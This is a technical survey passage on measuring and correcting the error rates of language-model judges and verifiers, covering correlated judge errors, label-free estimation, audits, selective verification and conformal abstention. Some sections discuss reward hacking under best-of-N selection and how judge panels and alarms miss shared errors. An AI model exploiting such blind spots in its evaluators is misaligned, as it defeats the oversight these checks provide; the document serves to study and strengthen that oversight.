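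A verifier of a different design may also repeat the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two "decision models" with ordinary language-model judges on 5,003 human-labelled items. Decision models return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and write no text. On the most confident errors of one decision model, Jev, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their mistakes were independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

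Some of these apparent errors may come from wrong human labels. If a label is wrong, every good judge will confidently contradict it, so a list of the most confident errors will contain many bad labels. The judges also tended to score more harshly than the human raters, which makes them agree with one another even if they share no false belief. Whatever the cause, combining the two designs improved accuracy only slightly. When Jev passed its least certain items to a language model, accuracy was at most 2.7 points above that of the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen using the labels.

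### Three leading judges with little overlap

The best evidence that verifiers' mistakes are more independent comes from judges of long agent outputs. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 cases in which a judge decided whether a research report or a record of a coding session met one specific requirement. Two groups of people labelled every case separately and then resolved their disagreements. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the sets of errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding. Peng and colleagues conclude that the models' individual tendencies cause more of the failures than the difficulty of the requirements does.

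An overlap of 16% is low, but the error rates were also low, and accurate judges overlap little by chance. If overlap is the number of errors two judges share divided by the number that either makes, independent judges with error rates of about 7% would overlap by 4%. The table gives approximate values of this measure for each study, calculated from its published averages.

| Checkers | Error rate | Overlap if independent | Overlap | Correlation |
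|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges of sentence pairs (Kohli) | 32% | 19% | 42% | 0.39 |
| Probes on false claims (Gorbett and colleagues) | 23% | 13% | 24% | 0.28 |
| Three judges of coding sessions (Peng and colleagues) | 13% | 7% | 21% | 0.24 |
| Three judges of research reports (Peng and colleagues) | 7% | 4% | 16% | 0.22 |

On this reading, the leading judges shared three to four times as many errors as independent judges would, and much of the contrast with the other studies comes from these judges' higher accuracy, though some real difference remains. If the judges of research reports had the correlation that Kohli measured, their errors would overlap by about 28%.

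The judges' different standards probably explain part of this remainder. On coding sessions, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as mandatory, while Gemini and Claude were more lenient and sometimes overlooked missing steps. A strict judge's false rejections and a lenient judge's false acceptances can never fall on the same item, so the two judges' errors will overlap little. This makes a joint check safer, because the strict judge rejects much of what the lenient one wrongly accepts. But low overlap overall is weak evidence about two lenient judges. Only 145 of the 843 coding requirements were unmet, and Gemini and Claude could share many false acceptances among those 145 without raising the overall overlap much.

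The tasks also differ in where the evidence is. The coding records averaged 49,400 tokens, and a judge can fail by overlooking one tool call among dozens. Such lapses are partly random. Peng and colleagues found that taking the majority of three to five verdicts from the same model improved its results, most of all on coding, which would not happen if the model made the same mistakes every time. Adding more verdicts brought little further gain. Careful labelling may also have reduced the mistakes the models shared, since the researchers removed ambiguous requirements on which all the models might have disagreed with the human label.

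If this explanation is right, the low overlap should carry over to other tasks where a judge only has to find the answer in the text. There is less reason to expect low overlap on the claim about the bank, because judges can't find the 2019 rate in the loan answer and have to rely on what they learned in training.

A developer also can't use the published overlap to determine how often a particular pair of judges will both accept a false answer. To measure that, the developer would have to count how often both accept answers known to be wrong. Without labels, Gorbett and colleagues can set only a lower bound on the rate, using cases where both checkers contradict themselves.

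## Can a verifier's error rates be estimated without labels?

Suppose two verifiers judge the same 1,000 answers. They always agree, and they accept 500. In one world they track truth, so the 500 accepted answers are right and the other 500 are wrong. In a second world they track fluency. They accept the 500 best-written answers, and since good writing here has nothing to do with being right, 250 of those are wrong. The false acceptance rate is zero in the first world and 50% in the second, but the votes are identical, so no calculation on the votes can recover it. Knowing that half of the answers are right wouldn't help either, because that is true in both worlds. (The detector that saw only true statements about the bank had a similar problem, since those statements fitted more than one possible truth.)

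Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* that disagreement between two verifiers is more informative than agreement, because one of them must be wrong each time they disagree. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this reasoning to build an alarm. A user who requires at least 96% accuracy from both verifiers allows them at most 80 mistakes in total on the 1,000 answers, so 100 disagreements prove that at least one verifier falls short. The alarm is never false, but its absence is little evidence that the verifiers are accurate, because two verifiers that both track fluency never set it off.

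### An error that every judge shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of the two-worlds problem for judges that give numerical scores. They treat each score as the answer's true quality plus the judge's error. If two judges give an answer 0.8 and 0.7, its quality may be 0.75, with errors of +0.05 and −0.05, or 0.45, with errors of +0.35 and +0.25. Adding any amount to an answer's quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. The amount can differ from answer to answer, as it would if all the judges rewarded fluency. Scores and disagreement therefore can't identify an error common to all judges without an outside measurement of quality, called an anchor, or further assumptions.

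Disagreement among judges measures only the part of their error that they don't share. Suppose each judge's error has a shared part with variance C and a separate part with variance U. When J judges average their scores, the error of the average has variance C + U/J, while the expected disagreement is U(J − 1)/J. A panel of four with C = 1 and U = 0.2 has a disagreement of 0.15 and an error variance of 1.05. A panel of four with C = 0 and U = 1 has five times the disagreement, 0.75, but about a quarter of the error variance, 0.25.

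Best-of-N sampling makes the shared part of the judges' errors more harmful, because it selects the answer with the highest average score, which may be one that all the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers that a small model gave to each of 120 school mathematics questions. Averaging all five judges raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over single judges and made the winning scores less inflated. But the average picked a correct answer for only 10% of the questions, though about 37% had one among the 32. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly picked more correct answers than the plain average.

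### Recovering accuracy from three verifiers

Estimation methods usually also assume conditional independence, which means that among correct answers, one verifier's mistakes don't help predict another's, and the same holds among wrong answers. Dawid and Skene used this assumption in 1979 to estimate error rates without an answer key. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2015) gave a simpler method that uses the covariances between the votes.

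Count an acceptance as +1 and a rejection as −1. A verifier's balanced accuracy π is the average of the share of correct answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects, so 0.5 is chance. Under conditional independence, the covariance between the votes of verifiers 1 and 2 is

(1 − b²)(2π₁ − 1)(2π₂ − 1),

where b is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. If half of the answers are correct, b is zero and the first factor disappears.

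Take three verifiers with balanced accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their values of 2π − 1 are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so the covariances are 0.48 for the first and second, 0.32 for the first and third, and 0.24 for the second and third. Anyone with the votes can compute these three numbers. Multiplying the two that involve the first verifier and dividing by the other one cancels out the second and third verifiers:

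√(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8.

The first verifier's balanced accuracy is therefore (1 + 0.8)/2, or 0.9. The same calculation, which uses no labels, gives 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two.

The square root could also be −0.8, since verifiers with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same covariances. The method rules this out by assuming that most of the verifiers are better than chance. If the share of correct answers is unknown, it can be estimated from the joint covariance of three verifiers' votes.

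### What a shared error does to the estimates

The estimates change if the first two verifiers share some mistakes, even when their accuracies stay the same. If they are wrong together on 5% of the answers, instead of the 2% that independence implies, their covariance rises from 0.48 to 0.60.

| Verifier | True balanced accuracy | Estimate without shared error | Estimate with shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
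| First | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Third | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The estimates now overstate the accuracy of the two verifiers that share mistakes and understate the accuracy of the third, which could catch those mistakes. Suppose the first two accept an answer and the third rejects it. If each verifier is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, the estimates imply a 98% chance that the answer is right. The true figure is 87%, so the answer is about six times as likely to be wrong as the developer thinks.

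These three verifiers' votes would not reveal the problem. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) explains that the votes of three yes/no labellers supply seven independent numbers and the model has seven unknowns, so no numbers are left to test the assumption. Four labellers supply 15 numbers for nine unknowns, which leaves six for testing it.

If we add a fourth independent verifier with an accuracy of 0.8, estimating the first verifier's accuracy from the second and third still gives 0.95, but estimating it from the third and fourth gives 0.90. The mismatch proves that some verifiers share errors, but not which ones, because the covariances would fit equally well if the third and fourth were the pair that shared errors.

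Votes can also pass the test when the assumption is false. If ten verifiers all track fluency and make independent mistakes in judging it, every covariance will fit, and the method will return each verifier's accuracy at detecting fluency.

Real judges do share many mistakes, as Kohli found with the panel of nine.

### How FUSE tries to reduce the dependence

Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, keep the moment method but first adjust the scores to make its assumption less false. They rely on the joint covariance of three verifiers' votes. Under conditional independence, dividing it by the covariance of the first two gives −2b(2π₃ − 1), which depends only on the third verifier. The ratio should therefore be the same whichever pair joins the third, and the amount it varies measures how badly the assumption fails. For one question with many sampled answers, FUSE then works as follows:

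1. It turns each verifier's scores into acceptances and rejections, and searches for the set of thresholds that makes the ratios vary least.
2. It applies the moment method to the resulting votes to estimate every verifier's error rates.
3. For every group of three verifiers, it uses these rates to calculate the probability that each answer is correct, and then averages over the groups.
4. It uses the averages as provisional labels to fit a logistic regression on the original scores, and returns the answer that the regression rates highest.

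Moving a threshold changes which answers a verifier gets wrong, and so how much its mistakes overlap with the other verifiers' mistakes, but it can't remove a false belief that all the verifiers share. The measure also misses shared errors when half of the answers are correct and all mistakes, shared or not, are equally common on correct and wrong answers, because the joint covariances are then zero either way. The worked example above is such a case, so FUSE would detect no problem there, even with the fourth verifier.

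Lee and colleagues tested FUSE on best-of-N selection. Two Llama models wrote 100 answers to each question, and up to 33 verifiers scored them. In two harder tests, Gemini 3 Pro answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam and a Qwen3 model answered modified olympiad problems, with 50 answers per question and seven or nine verifiers. They compared FUSE mainly with Weaver, an earlier method for weighting verifiers, which was given the true labels for 5% of the questions. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each method chose a correct answer.

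| Generator and questions | One random answer | Simple average of scores | Weaver | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.3 | 57.6 | 64.1 | 64.4 |
| Llama 70B, MMLU-Pro | 69.9 | 87.0 | 90.2 | 91.4 |
| Llama 8B, MATH500 | 49.9 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 83.9 |
| Llama 8B, GPQA (science) | 28.3 | 37.8 | 47.1 | 40.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 52.1 | 51.4 | 51.2 | 54.3 |
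| Qwen3 30B, olympiad problems | 53.3 | 63.8 | 62.1 | 63.8 |

FUSE beat simple averaging on all ten Llama tests and Weaver on five. Its worst loss to Weaver was 6.6 points, on GPQA with the 8B model. On the olympiad problems, FUSE only tied with simple averaging. The nine verifiers there were about equally accurate and nearly independent, so equal weights were already close to the best choice. On Humanity's Last Exam, simple averaging did slightly worse than picking an answer at random, while FUSE did 2.2 points better than random.

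Doing without labels helps when the available labels don't represent the questions being tested. On a mixture of five benchmarks, with labels only from GPQA, Weaver chose correctly for 58.4% of the 8B model's questions. Without labels, simple averaging reached 64.2% and FUSE 65.2%. FUSE's adjustments also matter, because the 2015 method without them did worse than simple averaging in seven of the ten Llama tests. Dawid and Skene's method did worse than averaging in all ten.

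These results are good evidence that votes without labels can improve selection, but much weaker evidence about error rates. Choosing the best of 100 answers requires only a good ranking, so FUSE could overstate every answer's chance of being correct by 10 points and still choose the same answers.

### Contradictions as certain errors

Gorbett and colleagues avoid the independence assumption by looking for mistakes that can be identified without labels. They give two checkers pairs of claims in which exactly one claim is true, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A checker that accepts both claims has accepted the false one, whichever one that is. If both checkers do this on the same pair, they share an error. The fraction of pairs on which this happens is the "consistency floor", a lower bound on how often both checkers accept the false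 claim.

Suppose two checkers judge 100 such pairs, with these results:

| Claims that both checkers accept | Pairs | Do they share an error? | Can an observer without labels be sure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Only the false one | 4 | Yes | No |
| Only the true one | 70 | No | No |
| Neither | 20 | No | Yes |

The checkers share an error on 10 pairs, but the floor is six. The other four can't be distinguished from the 70 pairs on which the checkers agree on the truth, because in all 74 cases they accept exactly one claim in common. Shared errors make up 12.5% of the 80 pairs on which the checkers accept a claim in common, and the floor is 7.5%. The only upper bound is 100%, because all 74 could be errors. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no other statistic computed from the verdicts can narrow this range without an assumption about which claims are true.

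They then measured the gap with real models, after adjusting the models' thresholds to remove their bias towards "yes". On three datasets of longer texts, the typical share of jointly accepted claims that were false ranged from 8% to 37%. The certified floor was between 2% and 11%. A developer who took a certified 11% as the full share could therefore be missing more than two-thirds of the false claims.

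The floor misses consistent errors, and training a checker to be consistent produces more of them. Gorbett and colleagues trained difference-of-means probes on both claims of each pair, which discourages a probe from accepting both. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the floor then certified only 5% of the shared errors. In 73% of the shared errors, both probes had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. When the probes were trained on only one claim of each pair, the floor certified 20%. A low floor can therefore mean either that two checkers share few errors or that their errors are consistent, as when a probe tracks the flat-rate calculation instead of the truth.

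The two claims in each pair also have to be incompatible. "The bank charged 6% in March 2019" and "the bank charged 7% in March 2019" are both true if the bank raised its rate from 6% to 7% in the middle of the month. Two checkers that accept both claims would then be right, but the floor would count a shared error.

Gorbett and colleagues compared the floor with an estimate from Dawid and Skene's method, which they used as a ceiling on how often two checkers accept the same false claim. On film reviews, the true rate was above this estimate for about two-thirds of the model pairs. The method had counted agreement on false claims as evidence that the claims were true.

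The floor gives a rate but doesn't identify the other false claims. To find them, Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two probes both accepted and ranked them by how close the less certain probe's score was to 0.5. On average, 23% of the most doubtful tenth were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims. The ranking uses no labels, although the probes were trained on some.

### Models that allow for shared mistakes

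Another option is to keep estimating from votes but drop the assumption that judges are independent. Dropping it can change the verdict as well as the confidence. Suppose half of the answers are right, and two judges with 70% accuracy are copies of each other. Both accept an answer, and a third judge with 80% accuracy rejects it. A method that treats all three as independent multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 7/3 twice and divides by 4, which gives a 58% chance. Counting the copies as one judge gives 37%.

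Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a model from statistical physics for this. The probability of a set of votes J₁, …, J_K, each 0 or 1, is proportional to

exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ),

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. The number hⱼ sets how readily judge j accepts, and Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k tend to accept together. If the W values are the same for correct and wrong answers, the best rule is still a weighted vote, though a method that ignores W will generally get the weights wrong. If they differ, the pattern of agreement is itself evidence.

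If every judge accepts half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, a single vote carries no information about whether an answer is correct. But if the judges vote almost independently on wrong answers and mostly together, for or against, on correct ones, a lopsided vote suggests a correct answer, even if most judges rejected it. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that in this case a rule based on lopsidedness makes almost no mistakes when there are enough judges, while a method that assumes independence gets no information from the votes. They also prove that even when each judge is better than chance, a method that assumes independence can keep making mistakes however many judges there are.

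That proof compares rules on the assumption that the judges' behavior is already known. Without labels, a developer would also have to establish that the judges vote together on correct answers and not on wrong ones. If half of the answers are correct, the votes would look the same if the judges instead voted together on wrong answers. A flexible model also has more unknowns. With three judges and separate W values for correct and wrong answers, there are 13 unknowns, but the vote frequencies provide only seven independent numbers. It takes five judges to provide as many numbers as unknowns, and even then a unique solution isn't guaranteed.

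Balasubramanian and colleagues report better results than the classical methods gave with six language-model judges on relevance, toxicity and summarisation tasks, so allowing for some dependence can help in practice. If the dependence can take any form, however, the votes no longer determine the error rates. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) allows for any form of dependence, because language models share so much of their training, and concludes that the data can then support only a range of values.

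### One model's surprise at another's answer

Votes discard much of what a second model computes, including the probabilities it assigns to tokens. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give a second model the question and the first model's answer, and record the probability it assigns to each token of that answer. Their score, cross-model perplexity, is one divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 scores about 1.2, and one with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 scores 10. A high score means that the second model would have been unlikely to write that answer, which suggests the answer may be wrong.

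The aim is to catch confident errors, which a model's own uncertainty can't reveal. Gorbett and Jana tested pairs of small models, with up to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the second model's surprise at the first model's answer separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the first model's entropy. A second model of the same size from another family worked as well on MMLU as a much stronger one. On GSM8K the advantage over entropy was small, 0.62 against 0.58. On trivia questions without a supporting passage, the first model's entropy was slightly better.

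Asking the second model directly whether the answer was right did much worse on MMLU, with an AUROC of 0.52. Having the second model solve the problem and comparing the two answers worked far better on GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.90, but it takes more computation because the model has to write out a solution.

The second model's perplexity stops indicating errors when both models have the same gaps in knowledge. When Qwen-7B read Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions with a supporting passage, its perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.85. The two models were almost equally accurate on these questions. Unusual phrasing can also raise the perplexity of a correct answer, even when the second model has the relevant knowledge. Perplexity only ranks answers, so a value of 10 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being wrong.

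### Anchors that may share the error

The remaining option in Afrin and Shihab's result is to compare the judges with an anchor, such as human ratings. A perfect anchor would be enough, but most anchors have errors of their own. If an anchor's errors are random, comparing every judge with it makes the judges appear to share those errors. Afrin and Shihab prove that two anchors solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. Such independence is hard to get with learned anchors. Afrin and Shihab compared two from different model families and found that the correlation between the anchors' scores was 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Because the second correlation is negative, the two anchors could not both have been good measures of the same quality on those prompts.

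Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, allows the anchors to share some of the judges' error. Let K be the covariance between two judges, M₁ and M₂ the covariances between the judges and each anchor, and P the covariance between the anchors. If the judges and anchors have only one error in common, the variance of true quality is

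(KP − M₁M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂).

With K = 2, P = 1.1, M₁ = 1.2 and M₂ = 1.5, this is 0.4/0.4, or 1, so quality and shared error each account for half of the covariance between the judges. A developer who assumed that the first anchor had none of the shared error would take its covariance with the judges, 1.2, as the variance of quality and underestimate the variance of the shared error by a fifth.

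The formula fails when an anchor contains the judges' shared error in full, because the denominator is then zero. This would happen if the anchor were human raters who overrate fluent answers exactly as much as the judges do, and the two worlds would again look the same. The estimator also assumes a single shared error, which implies that every pair of judges has the same covariance. Sunkavalli checks this before using the estimator, and both real panels, one of human raters and one of language models from six providers, failed the check. So far, the estimator has worked only in simulations.

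Even a perfect anchor can leave a lot of uncertainty if there is too little data. Afrin and Shihab tried to put an upper limit on the variance of a panel's error in school mathematics, using the official answers as one of their two anchors. With 80 questions, the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs of answers.

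## How many true labels does a calibrated verifier need?

A developer can have someone check a sample of the answers instead of guessing how verifiers' mistakes are related. Each check gives a true label, meaning a verdict from a source the developer trusts, such as an expert or the bank's own rate list. These labels take time or money to get, and the number needed depends on what the developer wants to claim.

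### A plain audit

Suppose a system has accepted 50,000 answers. A developer draws 200 at random, and an expert finds that 10 are wrong. The estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.7% to 9.0%. The interval would be almost the same for five million accepted answers, because its width depends on the sample size and hardly at all on how many answers were accepted.

For an error rate e estimated from n labels, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 · √(e(1 − e)/n). Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many labels.

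| Margin around an error rate of 5% | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| ±3 points | about 200 |
| ±2 points | about 460 |
| ±1 point | about 1,800 |
| ±0.5 points | about 7,300 |

These numbers are for one overall rate. To show that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right, the developer has to audit answers with scores near 0.9 separately. Ten score bands with 200 labels each take 2,000 labels, and 200 is still too few for the top band, where measuring an error rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500.

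The sample has to come from accepted answers. If a strict verifier accepts 15% of all answers, only about 30 of 200 labels drawn from the whole output are for answers users will see. The system must also use its real retry rule during sampling, because retries lower precision and an audit of first attempts would miss that drop. A sample of accepted answers can't measure the false rejection rate, which requires a second sample from the refusals.

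### Can a judge replace some of the labels?

A language-model judge can grade all 50,000 accepted answers, and the developer can use the 200 labels to correct the judge's bias. Suppose the judge passes 97% of the unlabelled answers. On the labelled ones, it passes 97.5% and the expert passes 95%. Subtracting this 2.5-point difference from 97% gives a corrected estimate of 94.5%.

This corrected estimate is unbiased, but it can be noisier than an estimate from the labels alone. For example, a judge might pass 95% of the correct answers and catch half of the wrong ones. If 95% of the accepted answers are correct, the corrected estimate then has about 1.5 times the variance of the labels-only estimate. A weighted average of the two fixes this, with about a third of the weight on the corrected estimate in this example.

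Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved a limit on how many labels such methods can save in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. No unbiased method that uses only the verdicts can make n true labels worth more than n/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone, however many answers the judge grades. For the judge above, ρ² is 0.14, so 200 labels are worth at most about 233.

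They also proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the graded model is right. The judge can then at best halve the number of labels needed. This limit is hard to escape in an audit of accepted answers, because most of them are already correct. If 95% are correct, the judge has to be right more than 95% of the time. The best judge that is right exactly 95% of the time would catch every wrong answer and reject an equal number of correct ones, which would make 200 labels as informative as about 380 without the judge.

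In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, Dorner and colleagues found that using a model as judge cut the number of true labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The limit also assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. A judge can save more labels on tasks where checking is much easier than answering, though a program can often check those answers instead.

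Corrected estimates can still be imprecise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimated how often people preferred one model's answers to another's, using judge verdicts and human labels for a random 10% of the items. The 90% intervals from three correction methods contained the true rate about as often as they should, but were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average.

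### Checking only the doubtful answers

An audit measures an error rate but lowers it only by catching the few wrong answers it finds. The two-threshold scheme of Kiyani and colleagues also uses true labels to decide individual cases, running a trusted check whenever a weaker verifier's score falls between the thresholds.

The best thresholds follow from the losses assigned to checks and errors. Let a trusted check have a loss of 1, accepting a wrong answer a loss of a, and rejecting a correct one a loss of b. If the score w is calibrated, the expected loss is a(1 − w) for accepting and bw for rejecting. Checking has the lowest expected loss when both of these exceed 1, which happens between w = 1/b and w = 1 − 1/a. With a = 10 and b = 5, the system rejects below 0.2, accepts above 0.9 and checks everything in between.

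Sharpness determines how much this saves. If a calibrated verifier scores every answer 0.72, every answer goes to the trusted check, at a cost of 1 each. If it instead scores about three quarters of the answers 0.95 and the rest 0.05, the average is still 0.72, but the system needs no trusted checks and its mistakes cost about 0.44 per answer.

The saving also depends on calibration. If only 80% of the answers that score 0.95 are right, accepting one leads to an average loss of 2, and the system should have checked it.

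Since developers rarely know that a score is calibrated, Kiyani and colleagues also give an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, that adjusts the thresholds as it runs. The developer sets a target α for the share of wrong answers the system accepts without a check, and a target β for the share of correct answers it rejects without one. The upper threshold moves only when a trusted check shows that an answer is wrong. It rises if the answer scored above the threshold and falls slightly if the answer scored below it.

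This can't work if the system never checks the answers it is confident about. A verifier that gives nearly every answer a high score would let wrong answers through, and no trusted check would reveal them. The algorithm therefore checks a random share of the confident cases and gives those checks more weight. If it checks one confident case in ten, each wrong answer it finds there counts ten times. With α = 5%, the threshold's upward and downward moves balance when one in 20 wrong answers scores above it.

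The guarantee requires no assumptions about the questions, the generator or the cheap verifier. With high probability, the share of wrong answers accepted so far is at most α plus a slack term that shrinks as wrong answers accumulate. The share of correct answers rejected is likewise at most β plus a slack term that shrinks as correct answers accumulate. With random checks on a tenth of confident cases, a step size of 0.05 and 95% probability, the slack is about 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers, 10 points after 10,000 and 3 points after 100,000. Actual performance was much better than the guarantee. On mathematics problems with α and β both set to 5%, the final error rates were between 4.3% and 5.3%.

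The saving in trusted checks was also substantial. In one experiment, a model filled in small Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time.

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Trusted checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Check every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Both targets at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Both targets at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Cheap verifier only | 33.6% | 0 |

On the hardest mathematics problems, where the weaker check's scores were less informative, the system reached 60% accuracy with 2 checks per problem. A system that always used the trusted check reached 63.5% with 2.8.

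The target α limits the false acceptance rate, not the share of accepted answers that are wrong. A developer who wants to promise a certain precision must therefore also know the generator's accuracy, and must lower α when the questions get harder.

### Choosing among several verifiers

A verifier that works well on easy questions may be overconfident on hard ones. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends the method to a pool of cheap verifiers. For each answer, the algorithm picks one verifier at random, favouring those that have so far had low costs and scores close to the trusted verdicts. Over time, its average loss approaches that of the best single verifier in the pool.

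The experiment used two small Qwen models as verifiers, which cost 10% and 20% as much as a trusted check. The algorithm solved 85.5% of 200 logic puzzles at a slightly lower total cost than the earlier method, which solved 75.0% with one verifier and 72.5% with the other. The algorithm accepted 18% of wrong answers, within the 20% target, while the single verifiers accepted 56% and 84%. The earlier guarantee is loose on short streams, and this stream had at most 1,000 answers.

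The choice between verifiers may not explain most of the improvement. The new algorithm also refits each verifier's scores using the share of the generator's other answers that agree with the one under review. That probably helps a lot, because the raw scores were poor. On mathematics, the verifiers gave wrong answers an average score of about 0.83.

A program graded the logic puzzles, but GPT-4o was the trusted check for mathematics and trivia questions. On those tasks, the guarantee limits how often the system accepts answers that GPT-4o would reject, so wrong answers that GPT-4o accepts don't count as errors.

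### Calibrating a whole panel

A developer with many judges could instead run all of them on every answer and use the labels to learn how to combine their votes. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues against the usual practice of keeping only the most accurate judges. A judge that was right on c of n labelled items gets a weight of ln((c + 1)/(n − c + 1)). A judge that was right on 70 of 100 gets +0.83. One that was right on 30 gets −0.83, so its vote counts in reverse and is as useful as the first judge's. A three-parameter curve fitted to the same labels then converts the weighted vote into a probability.

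Li compares panels by log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the panel assigns to the true verdict. On RewardBench, a panel of 104 judges reached a log loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the five most accurate judges needed more than 300.

These figures look too good. On a related benchmark, JudgeBench, the panel's majority vote was right 70.4% of the time, and its log loss after calibration was 0.023. Each item where the calibrated panel gives the true verdict less than an even chance adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, so an average of 0.023 allows this on at most about 3% of items. The calibrated panel would have to be right about 97% of the time, but rescaling a vote share does not normally add 27 points of accuracy. Possibly the data nearly always coded the correct verdict the same way, so the calibration curve could learn to predict that code regardless of the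 judges' votes. The comparison of 75 labels with 300 is therefore weak evidence about a real audit.

Li's theoretical argument doesn't depend on these figures. If the developer knows how the judges behave, an extra judge can't make the best calibrated prediction worse on average. If the developer has to estimate that behaviour from a few labels, an extra judge can make the prediction worse.

### A guarantee by abstaining

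Li's method has an optional last step, split conformal prediction, which can give a guarantee even if the probabilities are badly calibrated. It needs labelled items that played no part in fitting the verifier:

1. For each of n labelled answers, compute 1 minus the probability that the verifier gave to the true verdict ("correct" or "wrong").
2. Sort these numbers from small to large and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 labels and α = 10%, this is the 90th. Suppose it is 0.7.
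3. For a new answer, keep every verdict for which 1 minus its probability is at most 0.7.
4. If exactly one verdict remains, act on it. Otherwise abstain.

In this example, the system accepts answers whose probability of being correct is above 0.7, rejects those below 0.3 and abstains in between. At least 90% of the time, the verdicts it keeps include the true one, so it acts on a wrong verdict for at most 10% of all answers. The proof assumes only that the new answer and the labelled ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival was equally likely. Random draws from the same stream satisfy this.

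With α = 5%, 19 labels are enough for the guarantee to hold, because step 2 then selects the largest of the 19 numbers. But the 5% is an average over all the samples of 19 that the developer could draw. For about one sample in seven, the true verdict will be missing more than 10% of the time. With 999 labels, it will nearly always be missing between 3.5% and 6.5% of the time.

The 10% in the first example is also a share of all answers, including those on which the system abstains. If the system gives verdicts on only 40% of them, up to a quarter of those verdicts could be wrong. To promise an error rate among the accepted answers, the developer still has to audit those answers.

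### Looking accurate by refusing

A verifier can reach high precision by accepting very little. Consider two verifiers that judge the same 1,000 answers, of which 400 are correct:

| Verifier | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (r = 0.1, f = 0.1) | 360 | 60 | 86% |
| Strict (r = 0.9, f = 0.01) | 40 | 6 | 87% |

The two verifiers would score about equally in an audit of accepted answers, even though the strict one rejects nine in ten correct answers. Developers should therefore report coverage, the share of answers that the system accepts, alongside the error rate among those answers. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* plots the error rate at every level of coverage. That curve depends only on how the scores rank the answers. For example, if every correct answer scores 0.3 and every wrong one 0.2, the scores are badly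 calibrated, but a threshold of 0.25 separates the answers perfectly.

The same problem arises when a model leaves out relevant facts. Santillana (2026, *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*) had models explain Formula 1 strategy decisions from timing data. The data determine every relevant fact, such as the laps on which a driver stopped, so Santillana could count both the facts a model omitted and the claims it got wrong. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest share of supported claims of any model, at 89%, but it stated only 46% of the relevant facts and came last on a measure that combines the two.

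The model did not always behave this way. In English, Grok 4.3 stated 84% of the facts and had the best combined score of the leading models. When a prompt asked for every fact that the data supported, it stated only 27%. Its precision, the share of its claims that were supported, stayed at 88% and so did not reflect the loss of two thirds of the content.

In most applications, nobody has a complete list of relevant facts. Measuring what a verifier wrongly rejects is easier, because an expert can label a sample of the rejected answers.

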